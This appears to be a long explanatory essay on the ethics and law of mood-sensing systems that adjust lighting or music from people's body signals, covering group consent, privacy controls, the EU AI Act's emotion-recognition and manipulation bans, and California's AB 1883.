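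It is less clear who could exercise a right to group privacy. A work team can meet, decide and complain, but people whom software classes together as "tense on Mondays" may not know they are in a group. *Merging Minds* questions whether concepts that apply to individuals, such as autonomy, still apply to groups when technology links people's thinking. For a system that controls lamps, it would be a mistake to treat the office as a single mind that has consented, because the light could give Anna a headache even if the other nine people agreed to it.

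People who refuse a wristband may still be measured. *PrivyWave* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports that radar can detect the tiny chest movements of a heartbeat through clothes from three to five metres away. Ordinary smartphones can detect them with sound from up to about 1.5 metres away. *Vital Signs Monitoring with mmWave OFDM JCAS System* (2025) warns that an employer could monitor employees' stress this way without their consent. It also describes a method that separates the signals of two people 40 centimetres apart.

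Gao and colleagues built a pocket-sized silicone device that defends against this sensing by making small movements resembling heartbeats. A sensor with the right digital key can filter out these decoys, but other sensors can't separate them from the real heartbeat. In a test with 13 people, radar without the key was wrong by an average of 21.3 beats per minute, compared with 5.8 for radar with it. The device would help hide Anna's heartbeat, but it wouldn't protect her from the effects of the light or prevent inferences from her colleagues' data. It also makes the person who refused responsible for enforcing that refusal.

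### Can an employee, a pupil or a care-home resident consent?

Valid consent requires information, understanding, freedom to refuse and the ability to withdraw. The table shows where each condition is likely to fail.

| Condition | Employee | Pupil | Care-home resident with dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The employer may find new uses for the data later | The school may explain the system only to parents | Staff may explain it once, and the resident may forget |
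| Understanding | Possible, if someone explains the target and the likely errors | A child may understand "the lights follow your heartbeat" but not what a stored record could mean in ten years | May vary from day to day |
| Freedom | Pay and promotion depend on the people asking | Attendance is compulsory, and classmates may be watching | Food, washing and medicine depend on the people asking |
| Withdrawal | Can remove a wristband but not leave the office | Needs an adult's permission to leave | May be unable to object in words or walk out |

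The requirements for information and understanding also conflict. A sign reading "The lights respond to your heartbeat" is easy to understand but leaves out who sets the target, what the system stores and how often it is wrong. A 20-page notice could cover all of that, but few people would read it. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the transparency paradox.

For employees, the hardest condition of consent to meet is that it be given freely. Chowdhary, Suh and colleagues (2023), in *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?*, discussed an imaginary app with 15 people. The app would collect data from work devices and a wearable sensor, and managers would encourage workers to use it but not require them to. Several participants thought workers would feel they had to agree, for fear of disappointing a manager or losing their jobs. One would not raise objections with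 a manager because doing so could reveal that he was autistic. Most participants worked in technology and knew more about data systems than typical workers, who might find it even harder to question such an app.

The same participant thought managers should not know who had signed up, because that could change what counts as normal. In an office of ten, though, everyone can see who isn't wearing a wristband. The company could hide this by giving everyone an identical wristband with a private switch that turns off its sensors, as long as managers can't see how many wristbands are switched on.

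Chowdhary and colleagues used a stricter standard, which Planned Parenthood developed for sexual consent. It requires consent to be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. Because consent must be specific, Ben could agree to lamps that respond to his heartbeat without agreeing to a stored record of it. The enthusiasm requirement is harder to apply at work. Some participants said they accepted useful technology without any enthusiasm, and a manager's encouragement could make reluctant people pretend to be enthusiastic.

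Classmates as well as teachers can pressure pupils into taking part. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which its member states adopted in November 2025, treats peer pressure as implicit coercion. It also covers heart rate variability and skin conductance when used to infer mental states, so it is relevant to wristbands as well as EEG headbands. It says that healthy children should not use neurotechnology to optimise their performance, but permits medical uses and other well-justified, scientifically proven uses that serve the child's best interests. A school that wanted calmer lessons would have to show that the calm served the children.

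When a resident cannot decide, someone else may give proxy consent, ideally based on what the resident would have chosen. The resident's own willingness to take part, called assent, still matters even when it isn't enough to authorise anything. If a daughter agrees on her father's behalf but he pulls the wristband off every morning, he is not assenting. A mood system is rarely urgent, so his refusal should override her consent. The review *Ethical Governance Strategies for the Responsible Innovation of Neurotechnologies* describes consent as a continuing process in which researchers and clinicians keep checking whether a person is able to decide.

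### When the system changes the answer

A system that calms people may also make them less inclined to object to it. The review reports a similar concern about neurotechnology, that a treatment may alter the neural processes a patient needs to give consent. Lamps act on the brain much less directly than an implant does, but they could undermine consent if people who were able to refuse no longer thought it worth the trouble.

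A company could test for this when its staff decide whether to renew the system. It could ask people in half its offices, chosen at random, while the system is running, and people in the other half after a week of ordinary lighting. If 80% of the first half and 60% of the second want to continue, the lighting has probably affected the answers. The company couldn't tell from the gap alone which answer is better. People under the adjusted lighting might be too placid to object, or the others might have forgotten how pleasant it was. The company would be safer relying on the answers given under ordinary lighting, because otherwise the system could influence the decision to renew it.

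The problem is worse for the father in the care home, who may be able to object only by becoming agitated. A system that reduces agitation would then suppress his only way of refusing. Staff would need to switch the system off regularly and watch how he reacts when it comes back on.

### Five ways to decide for a group

Before anyone asks for consent, someone should decide whether the system is worth proposing. Barocas and Nissenbaum point out that in medicine, reviewers have judged the risks reasonable before a patient sees a consent form. Asking for Anna's consent shouldn't replace that judgement.

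**Unanimity** gives Anna the most protection, because the lamps stay on ordinary switches unless all ten people agree, but it is hard to achieve. If each person has a 90% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, all ten will agree about 35% of the time, and everyone in a class of 30 will agree about 4% of the time. One person could block a change that a colleague with migraines badly needs. The last person to hold out may also face growing pressure, although a secret ballot would help by showing only that at least one person had refused.

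**A majority vote** is quick, and people who share a room already have to compromise on things like temperature. But nine people's mild preferences can outvote one person's severe headache, and the same person can lose every time. Rank matters too. In two of the eight groups that Wu and colleagues interviewed, two supervisors worked with one doctoral student, who would lose any vote on which the supervisors agreed. A majority may fairly choose the brightness of a shared lamp, but it can't give anyone permission to read Anna's heartbeat.

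**Agreement through a union or works council**, an elected body that represents employees, lets workers refuse as a group, so that no individual is exposed. Representatives can hire experts and insist that managers never use readings for discipline. But they might also accept monitoring in exchange for higher pay or overlook a small minority, and many workplaces have no union or works council. UNESCO's Recommendation therefore requires employers to make decisions jointly with workers and their collectives, and to let each worker choose whether to opt in and leave at any time. This is the best of the five rules for measurement at work, but it leaves open how Anna could opt out of a ceiling lamp. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* also notes that the Recommendation is not legally binding.

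**Consent by a guardian or institution** lets people who can't decide for themselves use a system that might help them. But parents can consent only for their own children, so a class of 30 with one refusing family has the same problem as the office. The school could decide for everyone, but it may want quiet lessons more than the pupils do. A care home has a similar conflict of interest, because calm residents need less staff time. An institution's approval should therefore be required in addition to the guardian's consent and the person's own assent.

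**A complete ban** is the only rule that removes the pressure to agree. One participant in Chowdhary and colleagues' study did not want an employer to know anything about his health, even with his consent, and suggested that employers give staff $500 to spend on their health without asking how they use it. The benefits of closed-loop rooms are also unproven, and better ventilation and well-timed breaks don't require body data. However, a ban would stop friends from trying such a room together, and could deny a non-speaking child a rare way of being understood.

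The wristband and the lamp need different rules. The wristband should measure people only if they agree, or if a proxy agrees and they assent. For the lamp, a workable compromise is to let the group choose the settings while allowing anyone in the room to return it to ordinary lighting. The system shouldn't be used where people can't safely do this, such as in an office where objecting damages careers.

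### Practical controls

| Control | What it fixes | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| A visible target | People can find out what the system is trying to do to them | They may have no power to change it |
| Control by the group itself | Managers can't set the target alone | A majority can still impose it on a minority |
| Readings that stay on the person's device | There is no central record of anyone's body signals | The group's score can still expose someone |
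| No access for managers | Managers can't use the readings in appraisals | They can still judge people by how they look and sound |
| A manual override | Anyone can stop an unpleasant change at once | Some people can't press the button or ask for help |
| A real alternative space | People can avoid the lamps | They may miss conversations and decisions |
| Time limits | The system stops unless people renew it | People may renew it out of habit |
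| An outside audit | Someone independent checks promises that staff can't check | The auditor may depend on the company for work |

A display of the target should also give the reason for each change. One participant in Wu and colleagues' study wanted automatic curtains to indicate why they were opening or closing. A small screen could show "Target 0.4, reading 0.6, lamps dimmed by 20 points" and name the person who set the target.

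Wu and colleagues propose a shared dashboard or mobile app that shows light, temperature and noise and lets members suggest changes or vote on them. They have not tested it. None of these readings requires a body sensor, so a group that could see them and vote might not need wristbands. A trial could compare voting alone with voting plus body sensors to see whether the sensors add enough to justify the loss of privacy.

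Most of Wu and colleagues' participants wanted a smart room to give only general information about mood, and some worried about supervisors seeing more. A group average seems to meet that wish, and software can compute one without collecting individual scores. Gao and colleagues describe a method in which each sensor splits its reading into random parts and shares them with other sensors. For example, three people have scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The first wristband splits 0.6 into 0.9 and −0.3, the second splits 0.4 into 0.1 and 0.3, and the third splits 0.2 into −0.2 and 0.4. Each wristband keeps its first part and passes its second to the next wristband, and the third passes its second part to the first. Each then adds the part it kept to the part it received, so the wristbands report 1.3, −0.2 and 0.1. None of these is anyone's score, but they add up to 1.2, which gives the correct mean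 of 0.4.

An average can still expose someone who withdraws. Suppose the dashboard shows 0.50 for the nine people wearing wristbands, and it drops to 0.45 when Ben takes his off. If nobody else's score has changed, his was

9 × 0.50 − 8 × 0.45 = 0.90

Everyone who can see the dashboard can now work out that Ben was extremely agitated. Showing only "low", "medium" or "high", and updating the display once an hour, would make this much harder.

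An override needs a rule for disagreements, because a colleague could press start immediately after Anna presses stop. Stopping should return the lamps to ordinary lighting for the rest of the meeting, and nobody should have to give a name or a reason to press the button. An alternative room has to be as good as the main one, since moving Anna to a storeroom would punish her for refusing. A separate room suits people working alone, but in a meeting she would miss the discussion, so the group should switch the system off instead.

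A time limit protects people who may have become less willing to object, because the system stops if they do nothing. Asking them to renew too often could weaken that protection. One of Chowdhary and colleagues' participants compared repeated consent requests to website cookie notices, which people end up accepting or rejecting without thinking. Renewing consent every few months, after a week with the system off, would take less effort than answering a prompt before every meeting.

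An auditor should be able to inspect the target, the log of changes and every request for data, and to check without notice that wristbands are really off when their owners have switched them off. The auditor should also check whether people who refuse receive worse appraisals. That requires a list of who refused, which the auditor would have to keep from managers. One poor appraisal in an office of ten with one refuser proves little, so the comparison would have to cover many offices. Workers' representatives should help choose the auditor, who needs the power to switch the system off.

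## What does the law allow?

In the European Union, an employer probably can't dim the lights in response to staff arousal measured by wristbands, even if everyone in the office agrees. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans using AI to infer emotions at work and makes no exception for consent. A similar ban in California should take effect in January 2027. The two laws differ in the data they cover and the people they protect, and it is unclear how far either applies to the mood of a group.

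### Europe's ban on inferring emotions

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans AI systems that infer a person's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Regulators can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explains how the Commission interprets the Act's ban. *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the ban has applied since 2 February 2025. It also notes that the guidelines are not binding; only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

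According to the guidelines, the ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, which is personal data about someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Such data includes faces, voices, posture, heartbeats, EEG and the way a person types, but not what they write. Software may therefore infer that Ben is angry from the words of his message, but not from how he types it.

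Pain and fatigue count as physical states, not emotions. Detecting a smile is also allowed, as long as the software doesn't conclude that the person is happy. One of the guidelines' examples is a broadcaster that counts how often its presenters smile. By the same reasoning, Burger King's headsets could count how often staff in Europe say "thank you", but inferring their mood from their tone of voice would probably be illegal.

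Calling the arousal score a measure of "activation" is unlikely to make it legal. A company might argue that arousal is a physical state too, and Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* points out that the Act doesn't settle whether even stress is one. But the guidelines give "emotional arousal" as an example of what schools may not detect in students, and they rule out general monitoring of stress at work.

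Several of the guidelines' other examples resemble systems that companies and schools have already tried:

- Call centres may not track their employees' emotions, but they may track their customers'.
- Software may not infer the emotional tone of a team from voices and faces in video calls, even to prevent conflict.
- Schools may not use emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention, which would probably rule out headbands like those in Jinhua.
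- An employee may use emotion recognition for personal training if the results never reach human resources or affect the employee's job.

The medical and safety exceptions are narrow. Therapeutic systems must be certified medical devices, and detecting burnout or depression at work does not qualify. An employer may measure stress in someone who operates dangerous machines if high stress would create a specific danger, but may not use the data to judge that person's performance. An employer would find it hard to justify mood-sensing lamps in an ordinary office on safety grounds.

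### Europe's bans on manipulation

Reading emotions is only one half of a closed loop. Article 5(1)(a) could apply to the other half, because it bans harmful manipulation by AI in any setting and explicitly mentions groups. Four conditions must all hold:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently.
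4. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The room that calms staff before a pay cut might meet all four conditions. The guidelines list background sound or images that alter people's mood as an example of a manipulative technique, although the system in that example makes people more anxious. The company could reply that its staff heard accurate figures and were free to refuse. Whether losing 10% of one's pay is "significant" harm would vary from case to case because, under the guidelines, it depends on how severe, lasting and reversible the harm is.

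The company could not avoid the ban by showing that nobody intended to manipulate the staff. The guidelines also cover systems that learn manipulative techniques by themselves, so the ban covers more than Noggle's definition of manipulation, which depends on what the influencer believes.

The ban wouldn't cover a simple timer, because it isn't an AI system. The company could remove the wristbands and use a timer to dim the lamps at half past ten and play the same slow music. If the light and music cause most of the calm, staff would be almost as calm when asked to sign.

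Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they distort people's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. Unlike the manipulation ban, it doesn't require that the system impair anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The guidelines give the example of a care robot that forces an older person into activities and so damages their mental health. Loneliness doesn't count as a vulnerability under this article, and ordinary tiredness after a long shift probably doesn't either, though exploiting either could still break the manipulation ban.

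### Care settings and the 2026 amendments

Outside work and education, emotion recognition is generally legal in the EU but counts as "high-risk", which brings duties such as human oversight. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if someone substantially modifies them, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private care home could therefore buy a mood-sensing system in 2027 and use it for years without these safeguards.

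The Digital Omnibus also added bans on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. None of the eight changes that Orrick describes alters the emotion ban.

In the meantime, a care home must tell people when it is using an emotion recognition system, and a system that diagnoses or treats patients may also have to meet the rules on medical devices. The guidelines allow even subliminal techniques in lawful medical treatment if the patient or a legal representative explicitly consents. That exception wouldn't cover a home that used music to keep residents quiet for its staff's convenience.

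### Data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to personal data whether or not it is biometric, so it covers chatbots that read messages. Regulators used it against emotion recognition before the AI Act existed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* describes a 2022 case in which the Hungarian data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in voice recordings. The authority stressed that employees were vulnerable because they were subordinate to the bank.

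The GDPR counts data as biometric only if it allows someone to identify a person uniquely. The AI Act's definition doesn't require this, so a heart rate reading could be biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR. The GDPR might still give the reading extra protection as health data.

The United Kingdom is outside the AI Act, but its data protection regulator, the ICO, also treats these signals as sensitive. The ICO's *Immature biometric technologies could be discriminating against people* (2022) lists heartbeats and skin moisture among the data used for emotional analysis and warns that such analysis is far riskier than using biometrics to identify people.

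### California's AB 1883

California's AB 1883 bans employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict "an individual's emotional state" or to collect neural data. CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) reproduces the final text, which became Chapter 853 of the 2026 statutes. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

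The text gives no starting date. California laws generally take effect on 1 January of the following year (*California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*), so the ban should start on 1 January 2027.

AB 1883 covers more kinds of data than the European ban. It defines a "workplace surveillance tool" as almost anything, other than a person watching directly, that collects data about employees, and the data need not be biometric. Its ban therefore covers software that infers emotions from written messages. The privacy group EPIC likewise counts text analysis as emotion recognition.

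AB 1883 protects only employees. It would bar a school district, as an employer, from using AI to infer a teacher's mood from her voice, but it wouldn't stop the district from putting EEG headbands on her pupils.

The safety clause is badly worded. It permits surveillance tools "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. This could mean that all safety tools are legal, even those that infer emotions, or that only those that don't infer emotions are. An earlier version, described in an analysis by the California State Assembly, clearly allowed safety tools only if their AI did not infer emotional states. Legislators may have dropped that condition to loosen the rule or to shorten it. An employer who wants to monitor factory workers' stress near dangerous machinery therefore can't be sure whether the law allows it.

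The defence exemption is clearer. It covers work on aircraft and on products or services for national security, military, space or defence purposes, but only where surveillance is reasonably necessary to comply with a federal law, regulation or binding contract. It wouldn't cover a defence company that monitored staff to improve the mood of sales meetings.

An employer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $500 for each violation. The state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can enforce the law and ask a court to stop the surveillance or award punitive damages. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* notes that amendments removed employees' right to sue.

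AB 1883 doesn't define what counts as one violation. If a company monitored ten people for 250 working days, the maximum penalty would be $5,000 if each person counted as one violation, but $1.25 million if each person counted as one violation per day. A large company might treat $5,000 as a minor expense.

### Does a heartbeat count as neural data?

AB 1883 defines neural data as information generated by measuring the activity of an employee's central or peripheral nervous system, which clearly includes EEG data. The definition excludes anything "inferred from nonneural information".

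Skin conductance is harder to classify. Peripheral nerves control sweating, so measuring skin conductance could count as measuring nerve activity. But the sensor measures only the skin, and any conclusion about the nerves is an inference. Conclusions about the nerves drawn from heart rate are also inferences. The exclusion therefore probably covers both, though a court could read it differently.

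Because fNIRS infers brain activity from blood oxygen, an fNIRS cap might not collect "neural data" under this reading, even though it is designed to monitor the brain.

Inferring employees' emotional states is illegal whichever data the software uses, so the classification hardly matters for the office wristbands. It would matter if a company used AI to collect heart rate variability for another purpose, such as studying sleep.

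Connecticut's privacy law covers only measurements of the central nervous system, which leaves out skin conductance. Colorado protects neural data as sensitive only when a company uses or intends to use it to identify someone. In 2021, Chile amended its constitution to protect brain activity, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the headset maker Emotiv to delete a user's brain data.

UNESCO's non-binding Recommendation instead covers body signals whenever someone uses them to infer mental states. This is a better rule for mood systems because it depends on what the software is used to infer, not on which sensor it uses.

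### Four systems under the two laws

The table applies the laws to four systems. In the first three, an employer uses the system on its staff.

| System | European Union | California, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Wristbands that dim office lights | Probably illegal | Probably illegal |
| Chairs that sense only the group's posture | Uncertain if they infer a mood | Uncertain if they infer a mood |
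| A chatbot that reads team messages | Outside the emotion ban, but the GDPR and the manipulation ban still apply | Probably illegal if it infers how an employee feels |
| Music therapy on a dementia ward, guided by residents' body signals | Generally legal, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | AB 1883 doesn't protect residents, but it may prevent the therapist from wearing a sensor |

Averaging everyone's scores probably doesn't make the system legal, because the software first estimates each person's arousal. Keeping those estimates on the wristbands would improve privacy, but the software would still be estimating each person's arousal.

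The company could instead remove the arousal score and dim the lamps whenever the average heart rate passed 90. A fixed rule like this may not count as AI under California's definition, which requires a system that can infer how to generate its outputs. The designer would already have made the inference about emotion by assuming that a fast heartbeat means people need calming. A system that learned to link heart rate directly to brightness would count as AI, but it would be unclear whether it had inferred an emotion.

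Wu and colleagues' chairs calculated each person's centre of pressure. A chair system could combine these readings immediately and report only that "the group is restless". The AI Act's ban concerns the emotions of "a natural person", and AB 1883's concerns "an individual's" emotional state, so a company could argue that neither ban applies to a group.

The Future of Privacy Forum supports this argument, saying that the AI Act's definition of emotion recognition seems to leave out groups. The Commission's guidelines also exclude crowd-control systems that analyse the general mood of a place without inferring any individual's emotions. This exclusion could cover sensors on a street like Stratumseind.

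There are good arguments on the other side. The guidelines treat software that monitors a team's emotional tone in video calls as illegal, although that example involves identifying emotions from people's voices and faces. The AI Act's separate ban on using biometric data to infer traits such as religion applies only to systems that categorise people "individually", and the Bundesnetzagentur says it doesn't cover categorising a whole group. The emotion ban doesn't contain the word "individually", so it may be broader.

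The size of the group should matter, because "the team is bored" reveals much more about each of five colleagues than "the crowd is tense" reveals about any one of 15,000 visitors. An employer would be safer treating a small group's mood as information about individuals, or having the chairs report only how much people are moving, since that alone wouldn't count as inferring an emotion under either law.

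The chatbot GremoBot scored the sentiment of written messages, which Europe's ban on emotion recognition doesn't cover. A California employer that used it would probably break AB 1883, although the employer could argue that GremoBot reported only the team's average. If the chatbot joined voice calls and analysed people's tone of voice, the European ban would apply too.

Language models make it harder to tell which systems these laws cover. A general assistant may soften its reply to an angry message even if nobody designed it to detect anger. The Future of Privacy Forum says it is unclear whether the AI Act's ban covers systems that infer emotions only as a secondary function. AB 1883 bans using a tool "for" recognising emotions, which raises the same question.

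**Music therapy.** Under the guidelines, the ban on emotion recognition in the workplace doesn't cover care robots or emotion recognition during medical examinations, even though both are used where people work. The systems may sometimes pick up employees' emotions, as long as the employees aren't the target and aren't harmed as a result.

Measuring synchrony makes this more difficult because it requires readings from at least two people. In the dementia movement session, the dancers wore sensors as well. A synchrony score doesn't necessarily show what either person feels, but software that used it to detect "connection" might be inferring the therapist's emotions as well as the resident's.

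AB 1883 has no exception for consent, so a therapist employed by the home couldn't make this legal by volunteering. If she wore an EEG headset, an AI tool that collected her readings would be gathering neural data even if it inferred nothing about her feelings. The home could avoid the problem by measuring only the resident, but then it couldn't calculate the synchrony between resident and therapist.

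### Employers' objections

Detecting workers' fatigue remains legal in Europe because fatigue is a physical state. This matters for the objection that these bans prevent employers from protecting their staff. Wolters Kluwer notes that employers have a legal duty to protect workers' health, and gives the example of a headband that detects fatigue and brief lapses into sleep from brain waves. California's rule on neural data could be a bigger obstacle to using that headband, depending on how courts interpret the safety clause.

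The objection is weaker for offices. Wolters Kluwer argues that employers who monitor well-being in offices often have a closely related interest in tracking productivity. If a reliable burnout detector existed, banning it could still harm people who don't notice how exhausted they are. That potential harm is smaller for now because emotion inference is inaccurate.

Employers also object to the expense and legal risk. The California Hospital Association opposed AB 1883 through a coalition. Xinhua reports that the California Chamber of Commerce cited compliance costs and possible penalties when it opposed two other workplace AI bills, which Newsom signed the same day as AB 1883. Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center gives the opposing view in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026), saying that employers' monitoring had "literally no rules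 of the road".

Employers have a fair complaint about AB 1883's safety clause and its undefined violations. Clearer guidance from the Labor Commissioner would address both without removing the ban. Legislators had already narrowed the bill. The earlier version analysed in the California State Assembly's *AB 1883* (2026) also restricted facial recognition and inferences from the way people walk.

The most serious objection to a ban is that it overrides workers who want the technology. Someone who panics in meetings might want lamps that respond to her heartbeat. The reply is that an exception for consent would put pressure on reluctant colleagues to agree. In Europe, the guidelines allow an exception for private training, which could cover some tools whose results only the worker sees but doesn't clearly cover lamps that everyone shares.
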